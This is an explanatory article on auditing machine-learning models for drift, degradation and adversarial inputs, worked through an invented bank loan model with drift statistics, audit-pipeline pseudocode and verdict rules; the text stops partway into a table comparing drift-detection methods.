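# Auditing machine-learning models for drift, degradation and adversarial inputs

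## What is an audit of a model's robustness?

A predictive model is a program that uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its estimates fit a set of past cases. A robustness audit examines whether the people who depend on the model have reason to think it still works on new cases. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when its inputs or operating conditions change. It uses "audit" to mean a structured assessment of whether the available evidence supports a claim that a system has that ability.

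Much of an audit can be automated with an audit pipeline, a repeatable program that tests a fixed model against stated criteria and stores the evidence. The evidence includes a run manifest, a file that records the model version, data fingerprints (short codes that change if the data change), software versions, settings and random seeds of one run.

### Why a good test score can mislead

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are past cases they kept out of training. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but it does not show how the model will perform when the world changes. If a developer sets aside a random fifth of the past cases, those cases come from the same months, customers and economy as the rest, so a high score on them is evidence only about similar cases.

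Shuffling can also overstate a model's performance. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, point out that a random split of loans mixes periods, so the model learns from later loans and is then tested on earlier ones. As a result, it performs better in the laboratory than in use. They say this problem was neglected partly because the main public credit datasets had no dates. Researchers could not put training and test cases in chronological order until Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, released loans with timestamps.

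Bank supervisors had drawn a similar line earlier. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) treated performance on held-out samples as an important part of development but no substitute for back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with what happened in a period that the developers did not use. (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises US national banks.)

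### A loan model and what can go wrong with it

The following example is invented. A bank trained a logistic regression on its 2024 loan applications to predict default, and an auditor examines the model in 2026. A logistic regression multiplies each feature of the applicant by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum *z* into a probability:

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

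The bank treats a probability of 0.5 or more as a predicted default. The auditor has 10,000 reference cases, on which the bank last showed that the model worked, and 10,000 current cases, which the model receives now. Only 500 of the current cases have known outcomes, because most of the 2026 loans have not yet been repaid or defaulted on. The auditor is testing the claim that the model's accuracy, the share of cases it classifies correctly, is at least 0.80 on current applicants.

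Drift is a change over time in the distribution of the inputs (x), of the outcomes (y), or in the relation between them. Suppose the bank starts advertising to recent graduates. Short credit histories become common, but an applicant with any given set of features is as likely to default as before. This is covariate shift, in which P(x) changes but P(y | x), the probability of the outcome given the inputs, does not. Accuracy may fall if the model handles the new applicants badly, or rise if they are easy to classify.

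Label shift is a change in the frequency of the outcomes, P(y), while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a recession doubles the share of defaulters from 10% to 20%, and the new defaulters look just like the old ones on paper. If the model correctly classifies 85% of the people who repay and 50% of those who default, its accuracy falls from 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.815 to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.78. This is below the bank's threshold, even though the model classifies each kind of borrower as accurately as before. Qian and colleagues restrict label shift to problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. A default comes after the application, so pure label shift is an idealisation in lending.

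In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x), changes. For example, after interest rates rise, borrowers with the same incomes and debts as the reliable borrowers of 2024 may start missing their payments. P(x) may stay the same, in which case the auditor can't detect the problem from application forms alone and needs data on who repaid.

Real drift seldom fits a single category. As an example of covariate shift, Qian and colleagues describe a growing economy in which wages rise and a rule based on income slowly fails. But if borrowers earning $50,000 are now more likely to default than they used to be, the relation between income and default has also changed, which is concept shift. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), a paper on estimating how common each outcome is in new data, the data alone cannot distinguish covariate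 shift from label shift under the assumptions it adopts.

Degradation is a fall in the model's measured performance, such as the drop from 0.815 to 0.78 in the recession. Drift may or may not be the cause. The graduates might not affect accuracy, and a small fall measured on only 500 known outcomes might be due to chance.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model err. Suppose the weight on annual income is −0.04 per thousand dollars, and an applicant who will default receives a default probability of 0.52. If he overstates his income by $3,000, z falls by 0.12 and the probability drops to 0.49. The bank now wrongly expects him to repay, without any change in the population of applicants.

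An adversarial test needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants and can change. For example, a loan applicant wants a loan and knows that a higher income helps. He can misstate his income but cannot change his credit record. The perturbation budget is the largest change that the threat model allows, perhaps $3,000 in stated income. Auditors then report robust accuracy, the share of cases that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack they tried within the budget, or the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the unwanted output.

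### From a stress test to an audit

A stress test measures how a model behaves under a defined change to its inputs or operating conditions. The 2011 bank guidance recommended such tests over a wide range of inputs, including extreme values, to find where a model becomes unstable or inaccurate. The auditor of the loan model might add 10% to every current applicant's debts and find that 600 of the 10,000 predictions change. The test cannot establish whether 600 is too many, or whether a 10% rise in debt is a change worth worrying about.

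A risk assessment can stop at a ranked list of concerns, but an audit has to answer them. Owotogbe and colleagues say an audit should judge whether the evidence is adequate for the stated objective, and make clear the scope and limits of that judgement. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as a comparison of a product's actual behaviour with clearly articulated expectations. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) adds that an effective external audit must determine an outcome, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on.

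"The model is robust" gives an auditor nothing to compare a result with. A robustness claim is a statement that a named model keeps a stated level of behaviour under stated conditions. Owotogbe and colleagues illustrate it with an image classifier that has to stay accurate when the test images contain Gaussian noise, a random disturbance of the pixel values. The loan claim breaks down in the same way:

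| Part of the claim | Image classifier | Loan model |
|---|---|---|
| System | The classifier under test | The bank's default model, in one fixed version |
| Condition | Gaussian noise of a stated severity | Applications from 2026 |
| Metric | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Acceptance criterion | A specified minimum | At least 0.80 |

The acceptance criterion is the threshold a result must meet to support the claim. Somebody has to set it before testing, because an auditor who has already seen 0.78 can always find reasons why 0.75 would have been enough. Lam and colleagues also want criteria that allow an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain. The loan claim makes this difficult because it covers current applicants, including those the bank turns away, and the bank will never learn whether those people would have repaid. Either the bank narrows the claim to borrowers it accepts,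 or the auditor must defend an assumption about the people it rejects.

Evidence that a model is robust under one condition does not show that it is robust under another. A classifier that copes with noise may fail in fog, and a loan model that scores 0.80 on this year's applicants may still be easy to fool with a false income figure. The bank would need a separate claim about robustness to false figures, with its own threat model and budget. Besides test results, an auditor may use logs, monitoring records and development documents from the stages of the pipeline.

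### What auditors can see and whom they work for

The evidence an audit can gather also depends on the auditor's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the main kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can choose inputs, query the model and study its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the weights, the intermediate values that a neural network computes, and the gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. Grey-box access gives a partial view of these internals. Outside-the-box access covers the documents, data and code around the model, including training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

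Outside-the-box access provides a different kind of information from white-box access. An auditor with all of the loan model's weights still could not tell whether the bank had removed incomplete applications from the training data.

For a logistic regression, black-box access can reveal almost as much as white-box access. If the bank's system returns exact probabilities, the auditor can compute z = ln(p / (1 − p)) for each query, and z is a weighted sum. For a model with 20 features, 21 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all the weights. This method doesn't work for large neural networks, so what an auditor can find in them may depend on the kind of access.

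Auditors also differ in their ties to the developer. A bank's own validation staff are internal auditors, a consultancy the bank hires is a contracted auditor, and a regulator or university group with no contract with the bank is fully external. Much of the literature uses the terms first, second and third party instead, but writers disagree on how to define them, and the same consultancy can be second-party in one paper and independent in another. Raji and colleagues reserve "second party" for a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency buying the product, or for someone the counterparty hires. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) applies the label to the developer's own contractors and keeps "third party" for organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer. Lam and colleagues accept an auditor as independent even if the audited company pays it, provided that there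 are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

Sources disagree about what counts as an audit. Raji and colleagues observe that investigations by journalists, academics and non-profit organisations, though important, do not conventionally count as audits. *Addressing the regulatory gap*, however, lists audits by researchers and civil society among the main types of audit.

### Where the practice came from

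Banks were checking models under supervision well before machine learning became popular. The OCC had guidance for examining credit scoring models in 1997. Its *Risk Modeling* (2000) told national banks to keep model validators as independent as possible from model builders and to keep comparing a model's estimates with actual results. The OCC had seen banks seriously harm their profits and reputations by relying on wrong price or exposure estimates. The 2011 guidance made a principle of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people with enough influence to get a model changed.

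On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance, which had lasted fifteen years. They also withdrew the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and covers traditional statistical models and AI, except generative and agentic AI, which it leaves out as too new. It is explicitly non-binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

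The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the notion of covariate shift in 2000. Over the following decade, researchers gave related changes so many names, including "fracture points", that the terminology became an obstacle. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) grouped these changes under a single heading, and later work such as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) draws on its definitions of covariate, label and concept shift. Meanwhile, security researchers were studying spammers and fraudsters who adapted to the filters used against them. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too slight for a person to notice could make image-recognition networks give wrong answers, and the study of adversarial examples grew quickly afterwards.

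In the late 2010s, outsiders began to audit algorithms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested face recognition products regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues report that it began measuring them only in 2019, after the Gender Shades audit by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation. The institute had missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Legislators also adopted the idea of outside audits, and New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Proposals such as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would extend third-party assessment to the safety and security practices of the leading AI companies.

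Requirements for robustness audits are much newer. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 of them from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of their ratings, and their comments led to one more requirement, on external components and supply chains. Their approval is evidence that the requirements look sensible to people in the field, but Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tested whether they work in real audits.

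## How does an audit pipeline get from a claim to a verdict?

An audit pipeline starts from a claim, such as "the loan model is at least 80% accurate on current applicants", and ends with a verdict on whether the evidence supports it. The pseudocode below shows the stages for the invented loan model. A real pipeline would have the same stages but be written in a language such as Python or R.

```
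PLAN  (the auditor writes and dates this before any test)
  claim:    accuracy on current applicants is at least 0.80
  covers:   feature code, credit-bureau score, weights, 0.5 cut-off
  data:     10,000 reference cases
            10,000 current cases, 500 with known outcomes
  tests:    accuracy (decides; minimum 0.80, 95% interval)
            drift    (reports only)
  excluded cases: none

PIPELINE
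  plan = read the configuration file
  stop if any model file no longer matches its fingerprint

  define predict(applications):
      features = feature_code(applications)
      p = model(features)
      return p, and "default" if p >= 0.5, otherwise "repay"

  problems = check_data(plan.data)

  for each test in plan.tests:
      output = run test with predict, data, settings and seed
      save output, including any error message
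      result[test] = summary of output

  verdict = judge(result[accuracy], 0.80, problems)
  save run manifest, problems, results and verdict

define judge(r, minimum, problems):
  if r is missing or problems are serious: "not established"
  if r.low  >= minimum:                    "supported"
  if r.high <  minimum:                    "not supported"
  otherwise:                               "not established"
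```

### Fixing the claim and freezing the model

The first stage takes the bank's claims about its model and produces a written plan. Owotogbe and colleagues want the plan to specify the claim, the system's boundary, the conditions and failures it covers, the assumptions behind it and the reason for each exclusion.

The boundary matters because the regression is only one part of the bank's system. Other code turns each application into features, such as the debt-to-income ratio, and adds a score from a credit bureau, an outside company that rates borrowers. If the plan covered only the regression's weights, the bank could pass its audit while faulty feature code fed the model wrong numbers.

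The auditor then copies the model's files and computes a fingerprint of each one. The pipeline recomputes the fingerprints before every run and stops if any has changed. An auditor can easily fingerprint the weights but forget the 0.5 cut-off, which the bank could lower to 0.4 in a settings file without changing the model.

The credit bureau's scoring program runs on the bureau's own computers, so the auditor can't fingerprint it. The best available record may be the version number the bureau reports. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest that auditors list such outside components, assess how a failure or change in each could affect the system, and state how the lack of access limits the conclusion.

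### Giving every test the same way in

Every test calls the model through a single function, `predict`, which takes raw applications and returns probabilities and predicted outcomes. Without it, the accuracy test and the drift test might prepare the data differently, and the auditor would be comparing results from two slightly different systems. The shared function also lets the auditor replace the logistic regression with another kind of model without changing the tests.

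However, a mistake in `predict` affects every test. The loan model's weight of −0.04 applies to income in thousands of dollars. Suppose the auditor's function passes an income of $50,000 to the model as 50,000 instead of 50. The income term in *z* becomes −2,000 instead of −2, and the model predicts that almost everyone will repay. If 10% of borrowers default, this broken setup is 90% accurate and passes the audit.

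To catch such mistakes, the auditor can run `predict` on some past applications for which the bank logged the model's output. The probabilities should match those in the log.

### Checking the audit data

The data check takes in the reference and current cases and produces a list of problems. One of these is leakage, where the audit data contain information the model would not have in use. Suppose the model uses the number of phone calls between the bank and the applicant. If the bank exports today's count instead of the one from the day of the application, the count includes later calls about missed payments, and the model looks better than it is. Cases from the model's training data have a similar effect.

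The pipeline also looks for missing groups. Among the 2026 loans, short ones finish first, and a borrower who will default in three years has no outcome yet, so the 500 cases with known outcomes may contain too many short loans. The pipeline can compare these cases with all 10,000 current cases on loan length, income and credit history, and list the groups with few or no known outcomes. But it can't compare them on anything the bank didn't record.

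A serious gap makes the verdict "not established", however accurate the model is on the remaining cases. Even if the auditor finds no serious gap here, they are still assuming that the 500 resemble the other 9,500, including the applicants the bank rejected, and they have to state this alongside the verdict.

### Running the tests and keeping the outputs

The configuration file holds the plan in a form the program can read. It lists the tests to run, the settings for each, and the random seeds that make tests involving chance repeatable. Because the settings are in their own file, a reviewer can compare two short files to see what changed between the 2026 audit and the next one. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that a tool's default settings may not suit the claim, and want auditors to explain the settings they choose.

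The plan also marks which tests decide the verdict, and in the loan audit only accuracy does. The drift test may help explain a poor score, but drift alone would not show that accuracy had fallen below 0.80. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar distinction in describing a release procedure for systems in which a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. Each metric is set to "observe", "review" or "block", and "observe" metrics appear in the results without affecting the decision.

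The pipeline saves each test's raw output before comparing anything with the acceptance criterion, so that poor results stay on record. For the loan model, it saves a row for every applicant with the probability, the predicted outcome and the actual outcome if there is one. Another auditor can use these rows to recompute the accuracy, or to see how it would change at a different cut-off, without running the whole audit again. Loan records are personal data, so the auditor needs rules on who may read the files and how long to keep them.

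### Reaching one of three verdicts

Suppose the model is right about 410 of the 500 applicants with known outcomes, an accuracy of 0.82. This is above 0.80, but another 500 applicants would have given a slightly different score. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.786 to 0.854, which is a range of accuracies reasonably compatible with the result. Because the range includes values on both sides of 0.80, the verdict is "not established". The verdict would be "supported" if the whole range were at or above 0.80, and "not supported" if the whole range were below it.

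"Not supported" means that the auditor has evidence against the claim, while "not established" means that the evidence does not settle it. With only two verdicts, the auditor would have to pass or fail the loan model, and the data justify neither.

It also helps to record why a claim is not established, because the reason determines what to do next. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI systems that carry out research, labels each inconclusive result as either "audit incomplete" or "statistical uncertainty". An incomplete audit needs to be finished. The loan audit is a case of statistical uncertainty, so it needs more outcomes. If accuracy stayed at 0.82, the lower end of the interval would reach 0.80 at about 1,420 known outcomes.

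The order of the checks also matters. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), which examines whether AI benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, checks the data and the sample before interpreting any result. In one case, a system scored 0.340 on a test where the chance level was 0.333. This was less than the required two standard errors above chance (a standard error is the typical size of the random error in a score), so the verdict was "inconclusive" and the later steps did not apply.

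*AGO AI Quality Gate* adopts the principle of "no implicit pass", under which missing evidence can never lead to a release. Yet its formula for a single case returns "not evaluable" only when the case has no results. If one test passed and another crashed without leaving a result, the formula by itself would let the case through. Anyone copying the formula should count a crashed test as a failure. The loan pipeline avoids the problem by treating a missing accuracy result as "not established".

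A program can compute a verdict, but an organisation may want a person to be accountable for it. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* requires an independent authority to review and countersign a computed pass before it becomes a formal certificate.

### Why the criteria come before the results

An auditor who has seen the results can change the verdict by moving the threshold or, less obviously, by excluding some of the cases. Suppose 40 of the 500 applications were incomplete, and the model was right about 20 of them. Excluding those 40 raises the score from 410 out of 500, or 0.82, to 390 out of 460, or 0.848. The confidence interval becomes 0.815 to 0.881, and the verdict changes from "not established" to "supported".

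The plan has to settle the exclusions, the metric and the method for computing the interval, along with the threshold, before the auditor sees the errors. An auditor who leaves out incomplete applications after seeing the errors may have a good reason, for instance that the bank never runs the model on them, but could have found an equally good reason to keep them if the model had done well on them. The auditor can give a dated fingerprint of the plan to an outsider, who can later confirm that nobody has edited it.

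*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) recommends a similar practice for research. Researchers write down their planned analyses before they see the results, then report all of them and every departure from the plan. The practice is meant to discourage making choices that depend on the data and reusing the same test set. Repeated testing is a risk for the bank too, because a developer who tries enough versions of a model on the same 500 cases will eventually find one that passes by luck.

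*From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026) applies the idea to an AI system that rates how repetitive websites are. Its numerical thresholds were set before the model produced any outputs. If any check fails, the procedure withholds the automated scores but keeps the raw evidence available.

Criteria fixed early can still be poor ones. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* acknowledges that researchers can commit to a metric that is a poor guide to success in practice, or to unrepresentative data. The loan claim has this weakness. Like the broken `predict` function, a program that approves everybody would meet it, so a verdict of "supported" would not show that the model is useful for deciding who gets a loan.

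### Release gates and scheduled audits

A release gate is a set of tests that a new version of a model must pass before anyone uses it. A scheduled audit examines, at set intervals, a model already in use. The same pipeline can do both, but the evidence and consequences differ.

When the bank finished its model, a release gate could have tested it on the latest loans with known outcomes, but not on the applicants of 2026. A scheduled audit can test it on those applicants, although only after the model has affected some of them.

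Gates run often, so each run has to use few resources. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a gate for continuous integration, the practice of testing software automatically whenever somebody changes it. Users write the release condition, the error they will tolerate and the reliability they need in a small specialised language. The aim was to estimate accuracy to within one percentage point, with a reliability of 0.999, from about 2,000 labelled cases per test, which is four times as many as the loan auditor has.

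A gate and a scheduled audit also call for different responses to a verdict of "not established". At a gate, the bank can keep the old version until it has better evidence. In a scheduled audit, the model is already deciding on loans, and withdrawing it creates problems of its own. The plan should therefore state in advance what the bank will do, such as sending borderline applications to a loan officer until more loan outcomes are known.

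The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance combines the two approaches. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, and monitoring continues afterwards. If a bank has an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, the guidance suggests explaining the model's limitations to the people concerned and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

### When to audit again

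A verdict applies to a particular model under particular conditions, and some changes undermine it before the next scheduled audit. The loan model might need a new audit after any of the following events:

| Event | Example | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The bank refits the weights on 2025 loans | Everything, because the old verdict is about a different model |
| New data source | The bank takes incomes from payroll records instead of application forms | The comparison with logged outputs, the data checks and all tests |
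| New attack | Applicants find a way to alter their credit records | The adversarial tests, with a new threat model |
| Changed supplier | The credit bureau revises its scoring formula | The data checks and all tests |
| New use | The bank applies the model to small businesses | Everything, starting with a new claim |
| Warning sign | Defaults rise among approved borrowers | The data checks first, then the accuracy test |

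The bureau's change is the easiest to miss, because the bank's own files would still match their fingerprints. In its contract with the bureau, the bank could ask for notice of such changes. A new attack changes nothing in the model or the data. It weakens any claim about resistance to false information but does not affect the verdict on ordinary accuracy.

Running a full audit after every small change would be expensive, and some of the practitioners Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed objected to the idea, with one warning against "over-burdening low risk systems". Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that a change should trigger a new assessment if it could materially affect the claim, and that the size of the assessment should depend on the risk. They also advise checking automated alarms before treating them as evidence of a problem, since a sudden fall in applicants' recorded incomes may only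 mean that a column of data is missing. Scheduled audits are still necessary because some changes, such as a slow shift in who applies for loans, begin without a noticeable event.

### The evidence behind these requirements

Many of the features described above appear among the 43 requirements in Owotogbe and colleagues' study of October 2026. The researchers based the list on 74 studies, which they found by screening 2,890 records from three academic databases and Google Scholar. They then sent a survey to 1,720 people they had found on GitHub and LinkedIn. Of the 143 who replied, 128 gave usable answers.

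Agreement across their 5,504 ratings was 81.20%. It was highest for compatibility between audit tools and the system's infrastructure (88.28%) and for checking data quality (87.50%), and lowest for prioritizing the stakeholders most at risk (71.88%). The 44th requirement, on external components, is based on comments from two respondents and was added too late for anyone to rate it.

These ratings measure how relevant respondents think the requirements are, not whether following them improves audits. The sample is weak evidence even of a professional consensus, because only 8.31% of the people invited replied, 57% of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. Few people would disagree that an auditor should check data quality, and because every score is between 72% and 88%, the ratings are little help to an auditor who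 has time for only half of the list. The consulting firm Deloitte helped fund the research but, according to the paper, had no part in its design or analysis.

A more informative study would have several auditors examine the same system, some with the requirements and some without, and compare their findings. Owotogbe and colleagues propose this as future work.

### An older framework that starts from risks

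Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed a five-stage process for companies auditing their own systems before launch. It is known as SMACTR, after its stages:

- **Scoping:** the auditors review the intended use and the company's ethical principles, and assess who might be harmed.
- **Mapping:** they identify the people and components involved, interview staff and begin ranking the ways the system could fail.
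- **Artifact collection:** they gather documents on the model and its data, and may require the product team to write missing ones.
- **Testing:** they try to provoke the failures that ranked highest.
- **Reflection:** they compare the results with the principles, update the risk analysis and agree on a plan to fix the problems.

SMACTR follows an order similar to the loan pipeline's, but the pipeline tests a claim that somebody has already chosen, while auditors using SMACTR consider what could go wrong and whether the company should release the product at all. Raji and colleagues argue that the choice between reducing false positives and reducing false negatives is a question of values. The loan claim contains such a choice implicitly, because accuracy counts rejecting a reliable borrower and approving a defaulter as one error each, although these errors harm different people. An auditor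 who interviewed staff and considered the applicants might have objected to the claim before running any tests.

SMACTR is less definite about the verdict. Raji and colleagues expect a technical team to ask what level of performance is acceptable, and suggest that ethics could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, but they supply none. They also leave open how a company should decide which systems to audit. They acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine.

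Two invented products illustrate the audit process. For a photo booth that detects smiles, the auditors might recommend more diverse training data and a way for customers to opt in. For a tool that screens families for child abuse, where an error could separate a family or leave a child in danger, the audit might end with the company cancelling the project.

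## How does an auditor detect that the data have drifted?

The auditor of the loan model knows the outcomes of only 500 current cases but has the application forms for all 10,000. They can compare these forms with the 10,000 reference forms using a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of cases could have come from the same distribution. The test can reveal covariate shift years before the loans end, but it can't detect a pure concept shift.

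### Four ways to measure a change in one feature

Suppose the applicants fall into four income bands. The last column shows the gap between the two running totals of the shares, starting from the lowest band.

| Income band | Reference cases | Current cases | Gap in running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Second | 30% | 30% | 10 points |
| Third | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
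| Highest | 10% | 15% | 0 points |

Banks commonly measure such a change with the population stability index (PSI). If qⱼ is the share of reference cases in band j and pⱼ is the share of current cases, then

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The lowest band contributes (0.30 − 0.40) × ln(0.30 / 0.40) = 0.029. The second contributes nothing, the third 0.011 and the highest 0.020, so the PSI is 0.060.

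The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the running totals:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of cases with a value of x or less. For the income bands, D is 0.10.

The chi-squared test compares the number of cases observed in each band, O, with the number expected if both sets had the same shares, E:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The lowest band holds 4,000 reference cases and 3,000 current cases, so the expected count, E, is 3,500 for each. Adding the chi-squared contributions from all eight cells gives 298. With four bands, chance alone would produce a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time.

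The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

W = ∫ |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)| dx

If each band is $20,000 wide and everyone earns the midpoint of their band, W is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05) × $20,000 = $5,000.

| Measure | Data it suits | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | Categories, and numbers grouped into bands | Ignores the order of the bands; becomes infinite if a band is empty in only one set |
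| KS | Continuous numbers | Needs values with an order; often misses changes among the highest and lowest values |
| Chi-squared | Categories, such as branch or online applications | Ignores order; grows with the number of cases |
| Wasserstein | Numbers with meaningful units | Has no general threshold; a few extreme values can dominate it |

### A small change that is easy to detect

Credit scorers usually treat a population as stable if its PSI is below 0.1, as a rule of thumb. But the KS distance of 0.10 is about five times its 5% critical value. For n reference cases and m current cases, the critical value is about 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)), or 0.019 with 10,000 cases in each sample. If incomes had not changed, a KS distance above 0.019 would arise by chance at most 5% of the time.

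Both results are right, because the PSI rule is about how large a change is and the KS test is about whether there are enough data to detect it. Moving a tenth of the reference applicants to different bands would be enough to reproduce the current distribution, and credit scorers treat that as a small change. But with 10,000 cases in each sample, the KS test can detect much smaller changes.

If each sample had only 100 cases but the same percentages, the PSI would still be 0.060 and D would still be 0.10. But the KS critical value would rise to 0.19, so the auditor could no longer rule out chance.

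The auditor can also test the PSI for significance. If nothing has changed, the PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bands. For four bands and 10,000 cases in each sample (n = m = 10,000), the 5% critical value is only 0.0016, so a PSI of 0.060 is far more than chance would explain.

With enough data, an auditor can detect changes too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which men make up 50% of 100,000 past customers and 50.5% of 100,000 current ones. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the true share were still exactly 50%. Du Pisanie and colleagues expect that most practitioners would still regard the population as stable.

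### Where the PSI thresholds come from

Du Pisanie and colleagues attribute the thresholds for the population stability index (PSI) to Edward Lewis, who wrote *An Introduction to Credit Scoring* (1994). He proposed reading a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and anything higher as a substantial change. Others use a single threshold of 0.2, which Singh describes in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) as the standard industry setting.

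These thresholds stay the same whatever the number of cases or bands, although both affect how large a PSI can arise by chance. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring by drawing daily batches from a census dataset that did not change. He monitored 14 features, with ten bands for each and a threshold of 0.2. The PSI gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day and on 29 days with 100. With 200 cases there were fewer than two false alarms on average, and with 300 there were none. These results roughly match the chi-squared approximation, which gives an average PSI of about 0.18 by chance for 50 cases in ten bands.

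The statisticians Bilal Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo have argued for replacing the rule of thumb with critical values from the chi-squared distribution. This would prevent most false alarms in small samples, but in large samples it would again flag trivial changes as drift. The loan auditor, for example, would have to report drift whenever the PSI of the income bands exceeded 0.0016.

Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest an effect size instead, which measures the change in each band relative to its natural variability and does not depend on the number of cases. They recommend treating values above 0.1 as practically significant. The income bands score 0.12 by their formula, so the change is "practically significant" by this rule of thumb, although it is "stable" by another. Neither rule measures how the change affects the loan model's predictions. The auditor should report the size of the change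 with the test result and justify any threshold by its consequences for this model.

### Changes in how features combine

All four measures can be zero even when the applicants have changed a great deal. Suppose half of the bank's applicants have high incomes and half have high debts, both in the reference data and now:

| Applicants | Reference cases | Current cases |
|---|---|---|
| High income, high debt | 40% | 10% |
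| Low income, low debt | 40% | 10% |
| High income, low debt | 10% | 40% |
| Low income, high debt | 10% | 40% |

Tests of single features can't detect changes in the correlations between features, as Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. For example, the distributions of income and debt can each stay the same while applicants with low incomes and high debts, who are probably the most likely to default, go from 10% to 40% of the total.

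A chi-squared test on the four combinations would detect this change. However, a model with 20 features has 190 pairs of features and 1,140 groups of three, so auditors also use tests that compare whole cases.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar cases are within each set and between the sets. A function called a kernel turns the distance between two cases into a similarity, which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. A common choice is

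κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Then

MMD² = average κ within reference + average κ within current − 2 × average κ between the sets

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three terms roughly cancel. To find out how large MMD² could be by chance, the auditor pools the cases, then repeatedly relabels them "reference" and "current" at random and recalculates MMD². The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which MMD² is at least as large as it was with the original labels.

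With a suitable kernel and enough cases, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can in principle detect any difference between two distributions. But a change in one of 20 features may barely affect the distances between cases. The auditor also has to put the features on comparable scales, or incomes in dollars will dominate the distances. The full calculation is slow too, because 20,000 cases form about 200 million pairs.

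In a classifier two-sample test, the auditor trains a second model to tell reference cases from current ones, using half of each set, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the sets come from the same distribution, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with a success rate of 0.5. With 10,000 held-out cases, an accuracy above about 0.51 is evidence of drift. A classifier that used only the income bands could reach 0.55 by labelling everyone in the lowest band "reference" and everyone else "current".

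This test can detect only differences that the classifier can learn. In the example with income and debt, a decision tree could classify 80% of the cases correctly, but a logistic regression using the two features separately would do no better than chance, because neither feature has changed on its own.

The auditor can also run a KS test on the loan model's own predicted probabilities. In the reference data, high incomes tend to go with high debts, and their effects on *z* partly cancel. In the current data, low incomes tend to go with high debts and both raise *z*, so the predictions spread out even though neither feature's distribution has changed. This check takes little compute, but it misses changes in features the model does not use and changes whose effects on the predictions cancel out.

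### How the tests compare in experiments

Testing a model's outputs did best in an influential early comparison, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. They altered images from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing many examples of one class. They then measured how often each method detected the change:

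| Method | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
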